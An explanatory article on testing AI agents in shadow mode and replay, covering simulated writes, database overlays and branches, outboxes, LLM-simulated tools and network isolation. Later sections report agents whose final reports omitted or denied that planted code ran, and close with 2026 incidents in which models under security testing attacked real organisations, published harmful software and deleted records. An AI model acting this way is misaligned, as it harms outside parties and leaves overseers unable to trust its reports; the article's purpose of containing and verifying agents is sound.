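# Shadow mode and replay for testing AI agents before they gain write access

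## What shadow mode and replay are

Shadow mode tests an AI agent before its owners let it change anything. The agent works on real inputs, as it would after launch. A layer of software intercepts every action that would change something in the outside world, records it, and responds as if it had taken effect. In replay, engineers later pass the recorded actions through a different set of rules, or run the agent again from a recorded point, to find failures before launch or explain them afterwards.

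### Agents, tools and writes

An agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools. A tool is an ordinary software function, such as one that looks up an order. The model produces the tool's name and its arguments, the surrounding program runs the function, and the result goes back into the model's input before it chooses the next step. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), a paper on how repeatable such agents are, writes one run as

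$$\tau = [(t_1, a_1, r_1), (t_2, a_2, r_2), \dots, (t_L, a_L, r_L)].$$

Each group of three describes one call $j$, in which the agent used the tool $t_j$ with the arguments $a_j$ and got back the result $r_j$. The number of calls $L$ can differ between two runs on the same input. Each run ends in a decision, such as "refund granted".

Persistent state is data that outlasts the agent's run and that others rely on, such as database records, files, and account balances. A write is any tool call that changes persistent state or has an effect outside the system. Sending an email is a write even if no database changes. A call that only fetches information is a read.

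In an invented example, an online shop's support agent answers customers' tickets. It has one tool for reading, `read_order`, and three for writing: `issue_refund`, `update_record` and `send_email`. It proposes 400 refunds a day.

Until this agent makes its first write, misunderstanding a complaint, looking up the wrong order or settling on the wrong amount wastes a little computing time. A wrong `issue_refund` call takes money out of the shop's account and enters the refund in its books, and the shop then depends on the customer to get the money back. If one refund in a hundred is wrong, the shop has four such cases a day. It can't reliably recall a sent email either. Reads also carry some risk. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) lists search queries among the ways an agent leaks private text, so a lookup that sends customer data to an outside service has an effect outside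 the system and should count as a write.

### Three questions

Shadow mode is a method for finding out what an agent would do by running it on real inputs without letting it change real state. When the agent attempts a write, it receives a simulated reply that looks normal. A private copy or overlay of the real data, called the shadow state, holds the simulated changes so that the agent's later reads include them. Shadow mode also records each attempted write as an intent, a structured record of a single proposed action with its tool, arguments, target and context. An intent log stores the intents in order, along with the state and the rules in force at the time of each one.

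*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* defines shadow mode a little differently, as running on real inputs with side effects blocked. Blocking a side effect can lead to a different run than simulating it. An agent that gets an error back from `issue_refund` may try again, apologise to the customer or hand the ticket to a person. This shows developers how the agent handles a blocked refund, but little about what it does after a refund succeeds, which is what will mostly happen after launch.

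Policy replay shows how different rules would have treated an agent's past actions. It passes stored intents through a policy gate under different rules, without running the agent again. The gate is a check outside the model that allows, denies or defers each intent under written rules. An intent whose verdict changes is a decision flip. In Amazon's documentation for its agent platform, *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the example of a refund tool with a required limit of "$500 or less". The rule printed below it permits only amounts under 500, so a refund of exactly $500 meets the requirement but fails the rule. This error is easy to miss when reading the rule, but easy to find when someone corrects it and replays a few thousand stored refunds through both versions.

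Re-execution runs the agent again from a recorded point to show what would happen if the run were repeated. Some or all of the tool and model responses come from the record. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes using this when a team changes models. The new model receives exactly the tool results that the old one received, and a report compares the two step by step, including whether they reached the same verdict. The comparison is valid up to the point of divergence, the first place where the new run differs from the recorded one. For example, if the new model looks up an order that the old one never looked up, the record contains no result for that lookup.

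The word "replay" covers more than this. *NovaFabric* (2026), which presents a recorder for agent runs, lists five replay modes, three of which only inspect or score the record without running anything. The distinction matters for safety because an agent that runs again can also act again. An earlier paper on the same system, also titled *NovaFabric* (2026), describes a rerun that took the model's responses from the record but sent the tool calls to live systems. In one check, the rerun received its stored model response but also tried to open a real network connection to the machine named in the recording.

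"Shadow mode" is also ambiguous. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), which describes a policy gate for company agents, uses the term for a phase in which the gate judges real proposed actions but does not stop them. This tests the gate while the agent runs live. Amazon's platform has a similar setting for single rules, which AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* recommends for "shadow-testing" a new rule on real traffic. Both settings are useful for testing rules, but neither stops the agent's writes, which go ahead unless some other rule blocks them. Anyone told that a system "ran in shadow mode for a month" therefore needs to know whether the agent was in shadow mode or only the rules that check it.

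### How shadow mode differs from other release tests

Software teams already have several ways to try out a change before or during release. These methods differ from shadow mode and from one another in whether the inputs are real and whether the effects are real.

| Method | Are the inputs real? | Are the effects real? |
|---|---|---|
| Staging environment | Usually not: test cases or simulated customers | Only inside a copy of the system |
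| Dry run | Whatever the operator supplies, often a single case | No: the program lists what it would do |
| Backtest | Yes, from a past period | No |
| Shadow mode | Yes, as they arrive | No: the agent gets simulated answers |
| Canary release | Yes, a small share of live traffic | Yes |
| A/B test | Yes, divided between versions | Yes |

A staging environment is a copy of the production system that customers never touch. Testing in one is quick. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), on customer-service agents, reports running batches of 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes. These exposed failed tool calls and a server set up without the component that recognises tool calls. However, the tools that hold state returned synthetic answers, and according to the paper, the tests did not cover persistent state, side effects or the behaviour of the systems behind the tools.

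Shadow mode has part of the same gap, because a simulated refund does not show whether the payment system would have accepted a real one. To test this, GitHub's *Safe Rollout* suggests making real writes to a disposable, non-production target. GitHub calls this "shadow evaluation", but its "staged" mode, which previews proposed writes, is closer to shadow mode.

A dry run is even closer to shadow mode, but it can print its list of proposed writes and stop, because an ordinary program usually has its steps laid out in advance. An agent picks each step after seeing the result of the last one, so a shadow run has to supply a result for each proposed write and let the agent continue.

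Backtesting means running the candidate on stored past inputs. ezrules' *Shipping Rule Changes with Less Guesswork*, written for a product that applies rules to a stream of events, explains that a fixed window of history can miss a field that now arrives as text instead of a number, a seasonal pattern, or a new product upstream. Backtesting an agent also requires the data as it stood when the input first arrived. If the shop gives its agent a ticket from last March but lets `read_order` query today's database, the agent will see an order that was already refunded in March.

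In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used stored conversations at OpenAI on a large scale. They took real conversations up to a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They call this a single-turn approximation that may not fully reproduce the state of the tools. For an agent with write access, tool state is the part that matters most.

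Canary releases and A/B tests have real effects. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines canarying as a partial, time-limited deployment of a change together with its evaluation, and calls it effectively a form of A/B testing. The two usually differ in purpose, since a canary is meant to catch a bad release early and an A/B test to measure which version does better. In Google's example, a release that fails on 20% of requests receives 5% of traffic, which raises the overall error rate by one percentage point, and engineers then roll it back. A rollback does not undo an agent's writes, though. If the shop's agent handled 5% of its tickets for real, it would issue about 20 refunds a day, and withdrawing it would only prevent further ones. The order of stages in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* fits this risk, with tests on stored cases, simulations and sandboxes first, then shadow mode, then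 a canary.

### Where the practice comes from

Web companies tested new services out of users' sight well before there were AI agents to test. Facebook (2008) prepared its chat feature for 70 million users with a "dark launch", in which Facebook pages connected to the chat servers and simulated message sends without showing anything on the screen. Microsoft's *Shadow Testing* describes a related technique, mirrored traffic, in which a new version receives a copy of each live request. Engineers compare the new version's responses, which users never receive, with the current version's. Carmakers adopted the idea for driver assistance. According to Chapman (2016), in *Tesla to build self-driving tech into all cars*, Tesla's software was to run in "shadow mode" and log when it might have avoided or caused an accident, until the company had enough data to, in Elon Musk's words, "allow it to take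 action". In medicine, the equivalent is the silent trial, in which a model makes predictions about current patients and clinicians do not see them. *The silent trial* describes one for a model that detects obstructed kidneys in infants. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model's score fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 on new patients. The researchers traced the drop to changes in the patients' ages, which kidney was obstructed, and the image format. After corrections, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91. The review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* finds that silent trials are not yet standardised.

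### What agents add

The older systems mostly give one output for each input, and that output does not affect their next input, so a silent test of them can be clean. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes such a test in a hospital. Over six months in 2024, a model estimated the length of stay for 1,052 admissions. The estimates were stored where clinicians could not see them, so they could not affect how long patients stayed, and the researchers later compared them with the actual stays.

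In the notation above, the arguments $a_{j+1}$ depend on all the results up to $r_j$, so an early mistake affects later steps. If the support agent picks the wrong order in its first call, the refund, the record and the email will all be wrong but consistent with one another. In a shadow run, some of the results are simulated, and later steps read what earlier steps wrote. A poor simulation can therefore cause errors that the agent would never make in real use, or hide errors that it would make.

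### One ticket through a shadow run

A customer sends the invented shop a ticket saying that the kettle in order 48213 arrived with a cracked lid and asking for a refund. A clerk handles the ticket as usual, and the agent gets a copy.

The agent calls `read_order`. The layer lets reads through to the real database, which returns one kettle at $64, delivered three days ago, no refund so far. The agent then calls `issue_refund` for the full amount. This call never reaches the payment provider. The layer adds an intent to the log:

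| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Tool | `issue_refund` |
| Arguments | order 48213; $64.00; reason "damaged on arrival" |
| Target | the card that paid for order 48213 |
| Context | the ticket's text; second call of the run, after `read_order` |
| State at that moment | delivered; refunded so far: $0 |
| Rules in force | refunds up to $500 without a manager's approval; verdict: allow |

The agent gets a reply in the payment provider's usual format, with an invented refund number. It calls `update_record` to mark the order as refunded, which adds a second intent and changes the shadow state. Before emailing the customer, it looks up the order again and gets "refunded, $64" from the shadow state. The real database would still show "no refund", and an agent that saw this could reasonably issue the refund again, a double payment caused by the simulation itself. The agent then calls `send_email`,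 and the layer stores the text as a third intent without sending it.

An hour later the clerk opens the same ticket and offers a replacement lid, which the customer accepts. The agent's proposed refund differs from what the clerk did, but that difference alone doesn't show which of them handled the ticket better. Someone at the shop has to read the ticket and decide whether it was better to refund $64 or replace the cracked lid. The same caveat applies to rules in ezrules, where a shadow comparison measures how far the candidate's decisions differ from current ones, not whether they would have been correct.

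## How writes are simulated

Every write does two things: it returns a reply to the agent, and it changes data. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, a benchmark for simulated tools, treat these as two separate functions. If $s_j$ is the state of the data just before call $j$, and $t_j$, $a_j$ and $r_j$ are its tool, arguments and result as before, then

$$r_j = O(s_j, t_j, a_j), \qquad s_{j+1} = T(s_j, t_j, a_j).$$

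The function $O$ gives the reply, and $T$ gives the state from which the next call starts. A simulated write needs a substitute for both. A single line of code is often enough to imitate the reply, but the new state is harder to imitate because the agent may read any part of it later in the run.

### The missing refund

If the shop's layer returns only "success" for every `issue_refund` call and does nothing else, the ticket about the cracked kettle lid will go differently than it would after launch.

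| Step | After launch | With a bare "success" |
|---|---|---|
| `read_order` | Refunded so far: $0 | Refunded so far: $0 |
| `issue_refund`, $64 | Success | Success |
| `read_order` again | Refunded so far: $64 | Refunded so far: $0 |
| Likely next step | Email the customer | Pay again, ask a colleague for help, or tell the customer about a delay |

From the third step on, the order conflicts with the payment system, which would rarely happen after launch. Any of the reactions in the last row could be sensible in that situation, but none is good evidence of how the agent would handle an ordinary refund.

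The error can hide the agent's other mistakes. Suppose the agent rechecks the order after each of its 400 daily refunds, finds the refund missing, and pays again in one case out of ten. The intent log will then contain 40 double refunds a day that the simulation caused, making it hard to find the four refunds a day that, as assumed earlier, are wrong for other reasons.

The policy gate has to read the same shadow state as the agent. For example, a rule might limit total refunds on an order to its price. If the agent issues two simulated refunds that together exceed the price, neither appears in the real database. A gate that checks the total there finds $0 both times and allows both refunds.

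A bare "success" can also make an agent look better than it is. Payment providers reject some refunds, for example because the customer has closed the card account. An agent that only gets "success" never has to deal with a rejection, so a shadow run can't show whether it would try another method, give up, or tell the customer the money is on its way.

### Stub replies

A stub is code that returns a prepared reply without performing the write. It takes minutes to code and is good enough when nothing later in the run depends on the write, such as when the agent sends an email as its last step.

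Developers can improve a stub by having it check the arguments, insert the right order number and sometimes return an error. But they often have only the tool's documentation to work from, which is a poor guide to how tools fail. *MCP-Persona* (2026), a benchmark of agents on personal applications, compares simulated tools based on documentation alone with ones also based on data about the real tools' behaviour. The researchers reconstructed the state before each recorded call and loaded it into the simulator, so that missing data, such as a user account, couldn't make a reply wrong. The tools based on documentation alone gave generic error messages where the real server gave its own codes and formats. The tools with behavioural data scored about three times as high on two measures of textual similarity to the real replies. Realistic errors matter in shadow mode because an agent uses the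 error message to decide whether to retry, correct its arguments or stop.

### Dry runs by the target system

Some services offer a dry run, in which they check a request marked as a test and report the result without carrying it out. The reply is more reliable than a stub's because it comes from the system that would handle the real write. For example, a dry run can show that the payment provider would reject a refund to a closed account. The checks vary by provider, and a dry run may check the request's format but not the account balance. It also leaves the state unchanged, so the agent's next `read_order` still returns $0.

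A database transaction, a group of changes that takes effect all together or not at all, can solve this second problem. The layer opens a transaction at the start of the ticket, runs the agent's changes inside it, and cancels it at the end. Until then, the agent sees its changes when it reads the data, while everyone else still sees the old data.

Running an agent's writes in a database transaction and then cancelling it only works for short, simple runs. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of databases for agents, found that cancelled transactions were fast and used few resources, but only on a narrow subset of the tasks tested. Databases are designed for brief transactions. If one stays open while a language model works through a ticket, the database has to keep old versions of rows that it would otherwise clear away. An open transaction also can't be saved and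 reopened the next day. In shadow mode, a clerk is handling the same ticket for real. The database locks the rows that the agent's transaction has changed, so the clerk may have to wait for the test to finish before updating the order.

### Overlays

An overlay stores the agent's changes separately and merges them into whatever the agent reads. Roy and Hölzel (2026), in *Copy-on-Write Scoring*, built one for PostgreSQL, a widely used database. Applied to the shop's `orders` table, their method has four steps:

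1. It renames `orders` to `orders_base`. This table still holds the real data.
2. It creates an empty table, `orders_changes`, with the same columns and four more, for the session, the operation, the time and whether the agent deleted the row.
3. It creates a view named `orders`. A view is a stored query that programs can read as if it were a table. This one returns the rows of `orders_base`, but replaces any row that the agent has changed in this session with the agent's version.
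4. It adds triggers, which are instructions that the database runs automatically when someone tries to change data. When the agent updates a row in `orders`, a trigger copies the row to `orders_changes` and updates only the copy.

The agent's tools still use the name `orders` for reads and writes, so their queries don't need to change. After the agent marks order 48213 as refunded, the database holds two versions of that row. The agent reads the version with the refund, and the clerk reads the one without it.

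The application has to send a session number and an operation number with each agent request. In Plane, an open-source project management program, this took Roy and Hölzel about 250 lines of code, and their recording tools took another 540. They leave complex triggers, such as ones that set off other triggers, to future work. If the shop's database automatically deletes an order's lines along with the order, the shop would have to test whether the overlay reproduces this. The shop should also consider where to install the overlay. Installing it on the production database would be a considerable change for a safe test, because all of the shop's ordinary traffic would also pass through the new views.

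In return, the shop gets a list of every row the agent changed. This can reveal mistakes that a check of the requested result would miss. Roy and Hölzel tested five models on 20 tasks in Plane, twice each, using sample data. For each task they had a reference run, which Claude Opus 4.6 carried out and they reviewed. They then compared the changed rows in the two runs:

$$\text{row score} = \frac{m}{m + u + x}.$$

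Here $m$ is the number of rows that changed in both runs, $u$ the number that changed only in the reference run, and $x$ the number that changed only in the agent's run (extra rows). On one task where the reference run needed five write calls, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite changed 47 extra rows, giving tasks labels and assignees that the request had not mentioned.

The average scores can hide how often a model writes extra rows. Flash-Lite scored 0.80 overall and GPT-4.1 only 0.32, on a measure that also includes how similar the written values were. But 22% of the rows Flash-Lite wrote had no counterpart in the reference run, compared with 8% for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 scored badly mainly because it reproduced only 16% of the reference rows. For someone deciding whether to grant write access, extra rows are usually a more serious problem than missing ones, because a missing change leaves work for a person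 to do, while an unwanted change may go unnoticed.

### Database branches

A branch is a separate, writable version of an entire database. It shares unchanged data with the original, and the system copies a piece of data only when someone changes it. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that at Neon, a database company, agents created 20 times as many branches as people did and rolled back changes 50 times as often.

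Ang and colleagues compared several systems and found a trade-off between fast branching and fast reading. Neon keeps a log of all changes and creates a branch by marking a point in it. Reading and writing data on a branch adds almost no overhead, but creating one took 25 times as long as in Dolt, a competing database, and switching between branches took up to 1,500 times as long. Dolt stores its data in a tree, much as version-control systems do. It creates branches almost instantly, but its reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes built up. None of the systems completed the full set of tasks within two hours.

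Those tasks were much more demanding than a typical shadow run. One of them creates branches from other branches, up to 25 levels deep. The support agent needs one branch per ticket, created directly from the main database and deleted afterwards, so slow reads on deep branches should matter less to the shop than how long a branch takes to create.

Branches and overlays also differ in how they handle changes that other people make during the run. A branch keeps the data as it was when the run began. An overlay like Roy and Hölzel's keeps showing new data, except in rows that the agent has changed. If a clerk edits order 48213 after the agent does, an agent using the overlay still reads its own version of the order, though it may also see a new entry elsewhere about a replacement lid. Neither approach is likely to cause trouble on a ticket that takes a minute, but over a day-long task a branch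 will leave the agent with old data and an overlay will leave it with inconsistent data.

The shop also has to decide how long to keep the shadow state. Suppose the customer writes again about the same kettle. If each run starts fresh, as Roy and Hölzel's did, the agent won't find the refund it proposed the first time and may propose it again, whereas after launch it would have seen the first refund. Keeping the shadow state from one ticket to the next fixes this, but the state then increasingly reflects what the agent would have done instead of what the clerks did. One compromise is to keep the changes for a case until the clerk closes it.

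Even a perfect copy of the database leaves out some of what an agent's writes affect and depend on. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a single web request from an agent starts background jobs, calls outside services, writes files and changes the database, with an outcome that also depends on the server's settings and what it holds in memory. In the support agent's refund, the payment provider makes the payment in its own system, which the shop can't copy. After launch, a successful payment leads to an entry in the shop's books, but a shadow run has no payment, so the shop has to write a rule that adds the $64 to the shadow state after a simulated refund. Such a rule is in effect a small model of the payment provider, and it can be wrong. If real refunds take ten minutes to appear and simulated ones appear at once, the shadow run won't show what the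 agent does during those ten minutes.

### Holding emails in a queue

The shop can't copy a customer's inbox either. The layer can instead put each outgoing email in a queue, with its address and full text, and give the agent the same reply the real email tool would. If the real tool returns "sent" but the layer returns "waiting for approval", the agent may stop and wait. If the agent can search its sent mail, the search also has to include the queue.

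Queues are easy to build, and they let reviewers read exactly what the agent would have sent. However, the emails are never sent, so the shadow run ends before customers can reply and the agent can respond. For example, a customer might have replied that a new lid was already on its way, and the agent might then have tried to cancel the refund.

### How Cordon combines these methods

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong et al., 2026) describes a system that combines shadow state with a queue for external effects, called an outbox. The system sits between the agent and its tools and treats a whole task as one transaction. It is designed to check the work of live agents, so it can commit the changes at the end. To use the same design for shadow mode, an operator would discard the changes every time.

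The paper's main example is an agent that investigates a failure in a computer system. It reads the system's logs, which happen to contain a secret access key. It then summarises the logs, writes a note on how to fix the problem and drafts a message to a team chat channel.

In the first phase, "prepare", the agent works normally. Cordon applies the agent's file changes to a shadow copy and uses this copy for later reads, so the agent can find the note it has just written. The chat message goes into the outbox with its destination, its permission status and a unique key that prevents Cordon from sending it twice after a crash. Cordon also gives every tool result an identifier and records which earlier results each later step used. These records form the lineage graph, which in the example contains a path from the logs through the summary to the message.

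In the "validate" phase, Cordon checks the whole task against the user's current intent, the agent's permissions and the operator's policy. One rule forbids any path from a secret to an external destination without authorisation. A check of individual calls would probably allow each step here, since the agent has to read the logs, summaries are routine, and the team expects a message. The problem is visible only in the path that connects the steps. Cordon can find that path even if the summary no longer quotes the key exactly, because the graph records where the summary came from. The rule may also stop harmless messages, since a summary that omits the key has the same path. In such cases Cordon can hold the message and ask a person to approve it.

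The last phase is "commit or abort". The paper gives the condition for a commit as

$$\text{commit}(T) \Rightarrow \text{valid}(T, C_t) \land \text{staged}(E) \land \text{recoverable}(W, D).$$

Cordon may commit the transaction $T$ only if $T$ passes the checks under the current constraints $C_t$, the external effects $E$ are still in the outbox, and Cordon can still undo the writes $W$ and deletions $D$. When it commits, Cordon copies the approved changes to the real files and sends the approved messages. When it aborts, it discards the shadow copy, cancels the messages and keeps a record for auditors. It cannot take back sent messages.

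Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each led to a harmful action, such as sending out a secret or deleting many files. Without protection, the agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Adapted versions of existing defences stopped 14, missed 26 and detected 5 only after the damage was done. Cordon stopped all 45 before they took effect. However, the same team built Cordon, adapted the other defences and designed the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon's checks cover. The result therefore shows that the checks work as intended, but it is weaker evidence of how many harmful actions Cordon would stop in a company's daily work, or how well the other defences would do if their own developers had set them up.

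Two smaller tests are more relevant to shadow mode. One checks whether working in a shadow copy disturbs the agent. On a subset of τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, the agent succeeded 90.0% of the time with Cordon and 87.5% without it, a difference the Cordon paper considers within measurement error. On a subset of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, it always succeeded either way. The simulation was therefore good enough for ordinary tasks of these kinds.

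In the other test, Chen and colleagues ran five scripted tasks that failed partway, undid the changes and then tried to continue, for 15 trials in total. After Cordon's rollback, all 15 could continue. After a simple restore with Git, the standard version-control tool for programmers, none could, and a typical run still had 73 differences in its files. Git had left untracked files in place. A more thorough clean-up with Git allowed 12 of the 15 to continue, but it didn't restore changed file permissions. A shadow copy that leaves out such details will give the agent a slightly different environment from the real one.

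Cordon's own work took up 22% to 23% of the running time, excluding time spent waiting for approvals. The prototype copies the working folder before each command, so large projects take longer to start. Cordon covers only the actions that pass through it. It blocks tools whose effects it can't observe, or records that they fall outside its control. A call that takes another route is not simulated, as in the NovaFabric rerun that tried to open a real network connection.

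### Replies from another language model

Some tools, such as a courier's tracking service, have no dry run, and the shop can't copy the data behind them. A second language model can simulate such a tool. It reads the agent's call, a description of the tool and the earlier steps of the run, then writes a plausible reply. Developers can set this up for almost any tool without access to the real one, but the model may invent false information or lose track of earlier writes.

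How well a simulator keeps track of earlier writes depends on where the state is stored. In *OccuBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, the state exists only in the text of the conversation so far, and the simulating model has to work it out again for each reply. If the model overlooks a refund made three calls earlier, its later replies will omit the refund, as a stub's would. *Gecko* (2026) reduces this risk by giving the model a short summary of what the earlier calls changed. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) keeps the state in a structured record, which the model must read before it decides what to change. Its instructions also require the model to note anything it made up. In a shadow run, reviewers could use these notes to give less weight to decisions that relied on invented data.

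### OpenAI's realism test

The largest test of this approach comes from Williams and colleagues, who needed realistic tools for their forecasts of how often new models misbehave. They used about 120,000 recorded runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by the company's own employees. GPT-5.4 had produced the original runs. The researchers had GPT-5.5 redo the final turn of each run, while another copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. They gave this simulator four aids:

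- The original run. If the new model makes the same call as the old one, the simulator can return the same result, including any temporary failure of a service. This helps less when the new model takes a very different path.
- The project's code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container. The simulator can run commands there and return the real output, provided they need no network access or outside data.
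- A searchable database of tool calls and replies from other conversations, which shows what each tool's replies normally look like.
- Read-only access to network services, so that the simulator can look up what a call would probably have returned.

To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated version of the final turn and asked it to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, about what guessing would produce. Each aid that the researchers tested separately helped, and the benefits added up.

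The same aids would help the shop, which could give the simulator the order data from the time of the ticket and an archive of the payment provider's past replies. The second and fourth aids are especially valuable because they replace invented results with real ones. The improvement is therefore partly a reason to use real systems wherever possible and a language model only for the remaining gaps.

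### Plausible replies can be wrong

The 49.5% figure means that this judge couldn't tell the two versions apart, not that the simulated tools returned the right results. The simulator and the judge were the same model, so they may make the same mistakes about what a tool's output looks like. The researchers also used agents to improve the simulator's and the judge's instructions in turn over eight rounds. A different judge, or a person who uses these tools every day, might notice differences that GPT-5.4 missed.

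A more basic problem is that a simulated reply can be wrong and still look normal. Suppose the kettle's buyer had already received a partial refund of $20, so the shop owed only another $44. If the simulated `read_order` omits the earlier refund, the agent refunds $64, and neither the agent nor a judge who reads the run can see the error. To find it, someone would have to compare the reply with the real order.

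Liu and colleagues did make such comparisons. They gave seven language models 400 tool calls from 167 small software environments, each with the current state and the tool's code. The models had to predict the reply and the changes to the data, and the researchers checked these predictions by running the code. The models almost always got the state right when a call changed nothing, but only 10% to 23% of the time when it changed something. For calls that changed the state, their predicted replies were often much more accurate. GLM-5, for example, got the reply exactly right 82% of the time and the state right 21% of the time.

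Accuracy fell quickly as the number of changes grew. The models were right in 36% to 72% of cases with one change, but none exceeded 4% with five. For four of the models, when a call made three or more changes and they got the new state wrong, their reply was still exactly right at least half the time. In those cases, an agent in a shadow run would get no sign that later reads would be wrong.

The models would probably do somewhat better in practice than these numbers suggest. The test required an exact match, even for values that are impossible to predict from the code, such as the time at which a program ran. The main results also come from models running without their step-by-step reasoning mode. But the models had the full current state and the tool's code, which a simulator of an outside company's service would not have. The safest approach for the shop is to let the language model write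 the reply and have ordinary code update the shadow state. A refund then always adds the right amount to the order, however the reply is worded.

The shop should also check its simulator against real replies, which it can collect when clerks use the tools, but the two don't have to match in every detail. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains models to simulate tools. Its grading instructions require objective facts to match the real reply exactly, while private or session-specific data only need to be valid and realistic. For a refund, the amount and the order's status must match. The refund number can be invented, as long as it has the right format and stays the same for the rest of the run.

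*Gecko* also tests its simulator by having a judge decide whether an agent completed its task, once from a run with real tools and once from a run with simulated ones. With real tools, the judge recognised 96.7% of the successes and 87.5% of the failures. The paper concludes that simulated replies are imperfect but still informative. The shop needs to know whether it would reach the same verdict on the agent with simulated tools as with real ones, and this kind of test comes closer to measuring that.

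## Keeping a shadow run away from real systems

A simulator can stop only the writes that reach it. The shop's `read_order` goes straight to the real database because it is classed as read-only. Most reads are harmless, but a tool meant only for reading can still have side effects, and an agent chooses its own reads, including ones that nobody at the shop anticipated.

### Reads with side effects

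The simulator can't tell from a request alone which links are safe for the agent to open. By convention, a request to fetch a web page should not change anything important. But clicking a link in an email normally sends this kind of request, so some companies also use it for confirmations, unsubscribes and approvals. Suppose a customer forwards an email and asks whether it really came from the shop. If the agent checks by opening a link that confirms a newsletter subscription, the customer is added to the mailing list.

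A shadow agent's database queries can delay other people's work even if the agent changes nothing. In PostgreSQL, some queries lock the rows they read, so a clerk may have to wait. Even an ordinary read holds a weak lock on the whole table, which doesn't affect the clerks directly. But if the read is slow, an engineer who wants to change the table's structure may wait a long time for the lock to be released, and everyone's later reads of the table queue behind that change.

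Other tools both read and write. A customer lookup may create a new record when it finds none, and opening a ticket may mark it "in progress", so that no clerk picks it up. Tools that run programs are the hardest to classify, because a routine program can make changes that aren't visible in the agent's command. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on a simple data-processing task in 90 trials. (The "shadowing" in the title is unrelated to shadow mode.) Each working folder contained a planted file that Python could load in place of one of its standard components. The planted code only left a harmless marker, and the agent's own work still succeeded. The code ran in 23 of the 45 trials where it replaced a component that programs usually load by name, and in 39 of the 45 where it replaced one that another library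 usually loads in the background.

A read can also leak private data, for example when the agent checks a delivery by searching the web for the customer's name and address. Chen and colleagues class a network request as an external effect, like a message. Attackers can provoke such requests through prompt injection, in which an agent treats text in a document or web page as instructions. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the security company Tenable found three flaws in Google's Gemini products, one of them in the browsing tool. According to OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerabilities Exposed Users to Data Theft Risks* (2025), attackers could have used prompt injection to extract users' locations and saved information before Google fixed the flaws. A shadow run uses real tickets, so a leak during one is as serious as a leak after launch.

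Even a read without any of these effects uses up capacity. The clerks still handle every ticket, so a shadow agent roughly doubles the lookups, and an agent that gets stuck may repeat the same one a hundred times. If the courier's tracking service allows the shop 1,000 requests an hour and the agent makes 900 of them, the clerks will start getting errors. The shop can give the agent its own, smaller quota and let it read from a replica, a copy of the database that is updated shortly after the original. A replica also prevents the agent's locks from blocking the clerks, though it may lack an order from a few seconds ago.

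### What isolation requires

Any action by the agent that could have an effect should go through the simulator. The shop should treat every tool as able to write until someone has checked what it does on the server. When the agent opens a link, the simulator can return a stored copy of the page, or refuse the request if there is no copy. This makes the test less realistic, but opening an unknown link on the live site could commit a customer to something.

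The shadow agent's credentials (the keys or passwords it uses to identify itself to other systems) should not permit writes, even if the simulator fails. The shop can give the agent a separate database account that can read orders but not change them, and no key for making payments. Then, if the simulator fails to intercept an `issue_refund` call, the payment provider rejects it.

Removing the permission is a stronger protection than intercepting the call. The payment provider checks permissions on every request, while interception has to work on every route to the provider, including an old script in the project folder and a tool that a colleague adds next month. If the simulator crashes, or someone forgets to switch it on, the shop may pay out real refunds, whereas removing one permission too many only loses the shop a test run. It is also easier to check a key's permissions than to list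 every route an agent might find.

A read-only key doesn't prevent actions that need no key, such as opening a confirmation link or filling in a public form, and the agent may find someone else's key in a log or a settings file. The network should block all outgoing connections except those on a short list. For the shop, the list would contain the model, the simulator and the replica. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out similar rules for firms that test the company's models for hacking ability. Under those rules, the test environment may connect only to the model by default, and the access key stays outside the environment so that the agent can't copy it.

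Finally, a monitor independent of both the agent and the simulator should record what changed. The simulator's log can't include calls that bypassed it, and the agent's own account may be incomplete. Yang and colleagues recorded file changes from outside the agent's environment. The planted code ran in 62 trials, and in 49 of these the agent's final report didn't mention the security problem. In three reports, the agent denied that the code had run, once after 19 recorded runs. In ten trials, the agent had deleted or overwritten the marker, so inspecting the folder afterwards could also have missed what happened. The agents weren't necessarily hiding anything, since they explicitly recognised how the planted file worked in only 29 of the 90 trials. For independent evidence, the shop could use the database's audit log, the payment provider's list of refunds and a record of blocked connections.

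### Tests that reached real organisations

In 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations during security tests run by the same firm, Irregular. Irregular has agents try to break into a fictional company's systems and find a hidden piece of data, to measure how much harm the models could do in an attacker's hands.

Anthropic reported first, on 30 July. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts told its model, Claude, that it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic and Irregular both believed that the environment was closed, but a misunderstanding between them had left the connection open. Anthropic found this out only when it reviewed 141,006 past test runs, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.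 The review turned up three incidents:

- In four runs, Claude attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name. It extracted login details and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- In another run, it published harmful software in a public code library. The software was available for about an hour, and 15 outside systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, whose systems Claude then entered.
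- In the third incident, it broke into a company's application and stopped when it realised that the target was real.

In a later assessment, Anthropic reported that the model in the first incident had also deleted records. In its first search, the company had missed some runs with internet access, including one in January in which an early version of another model attacked a real target. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

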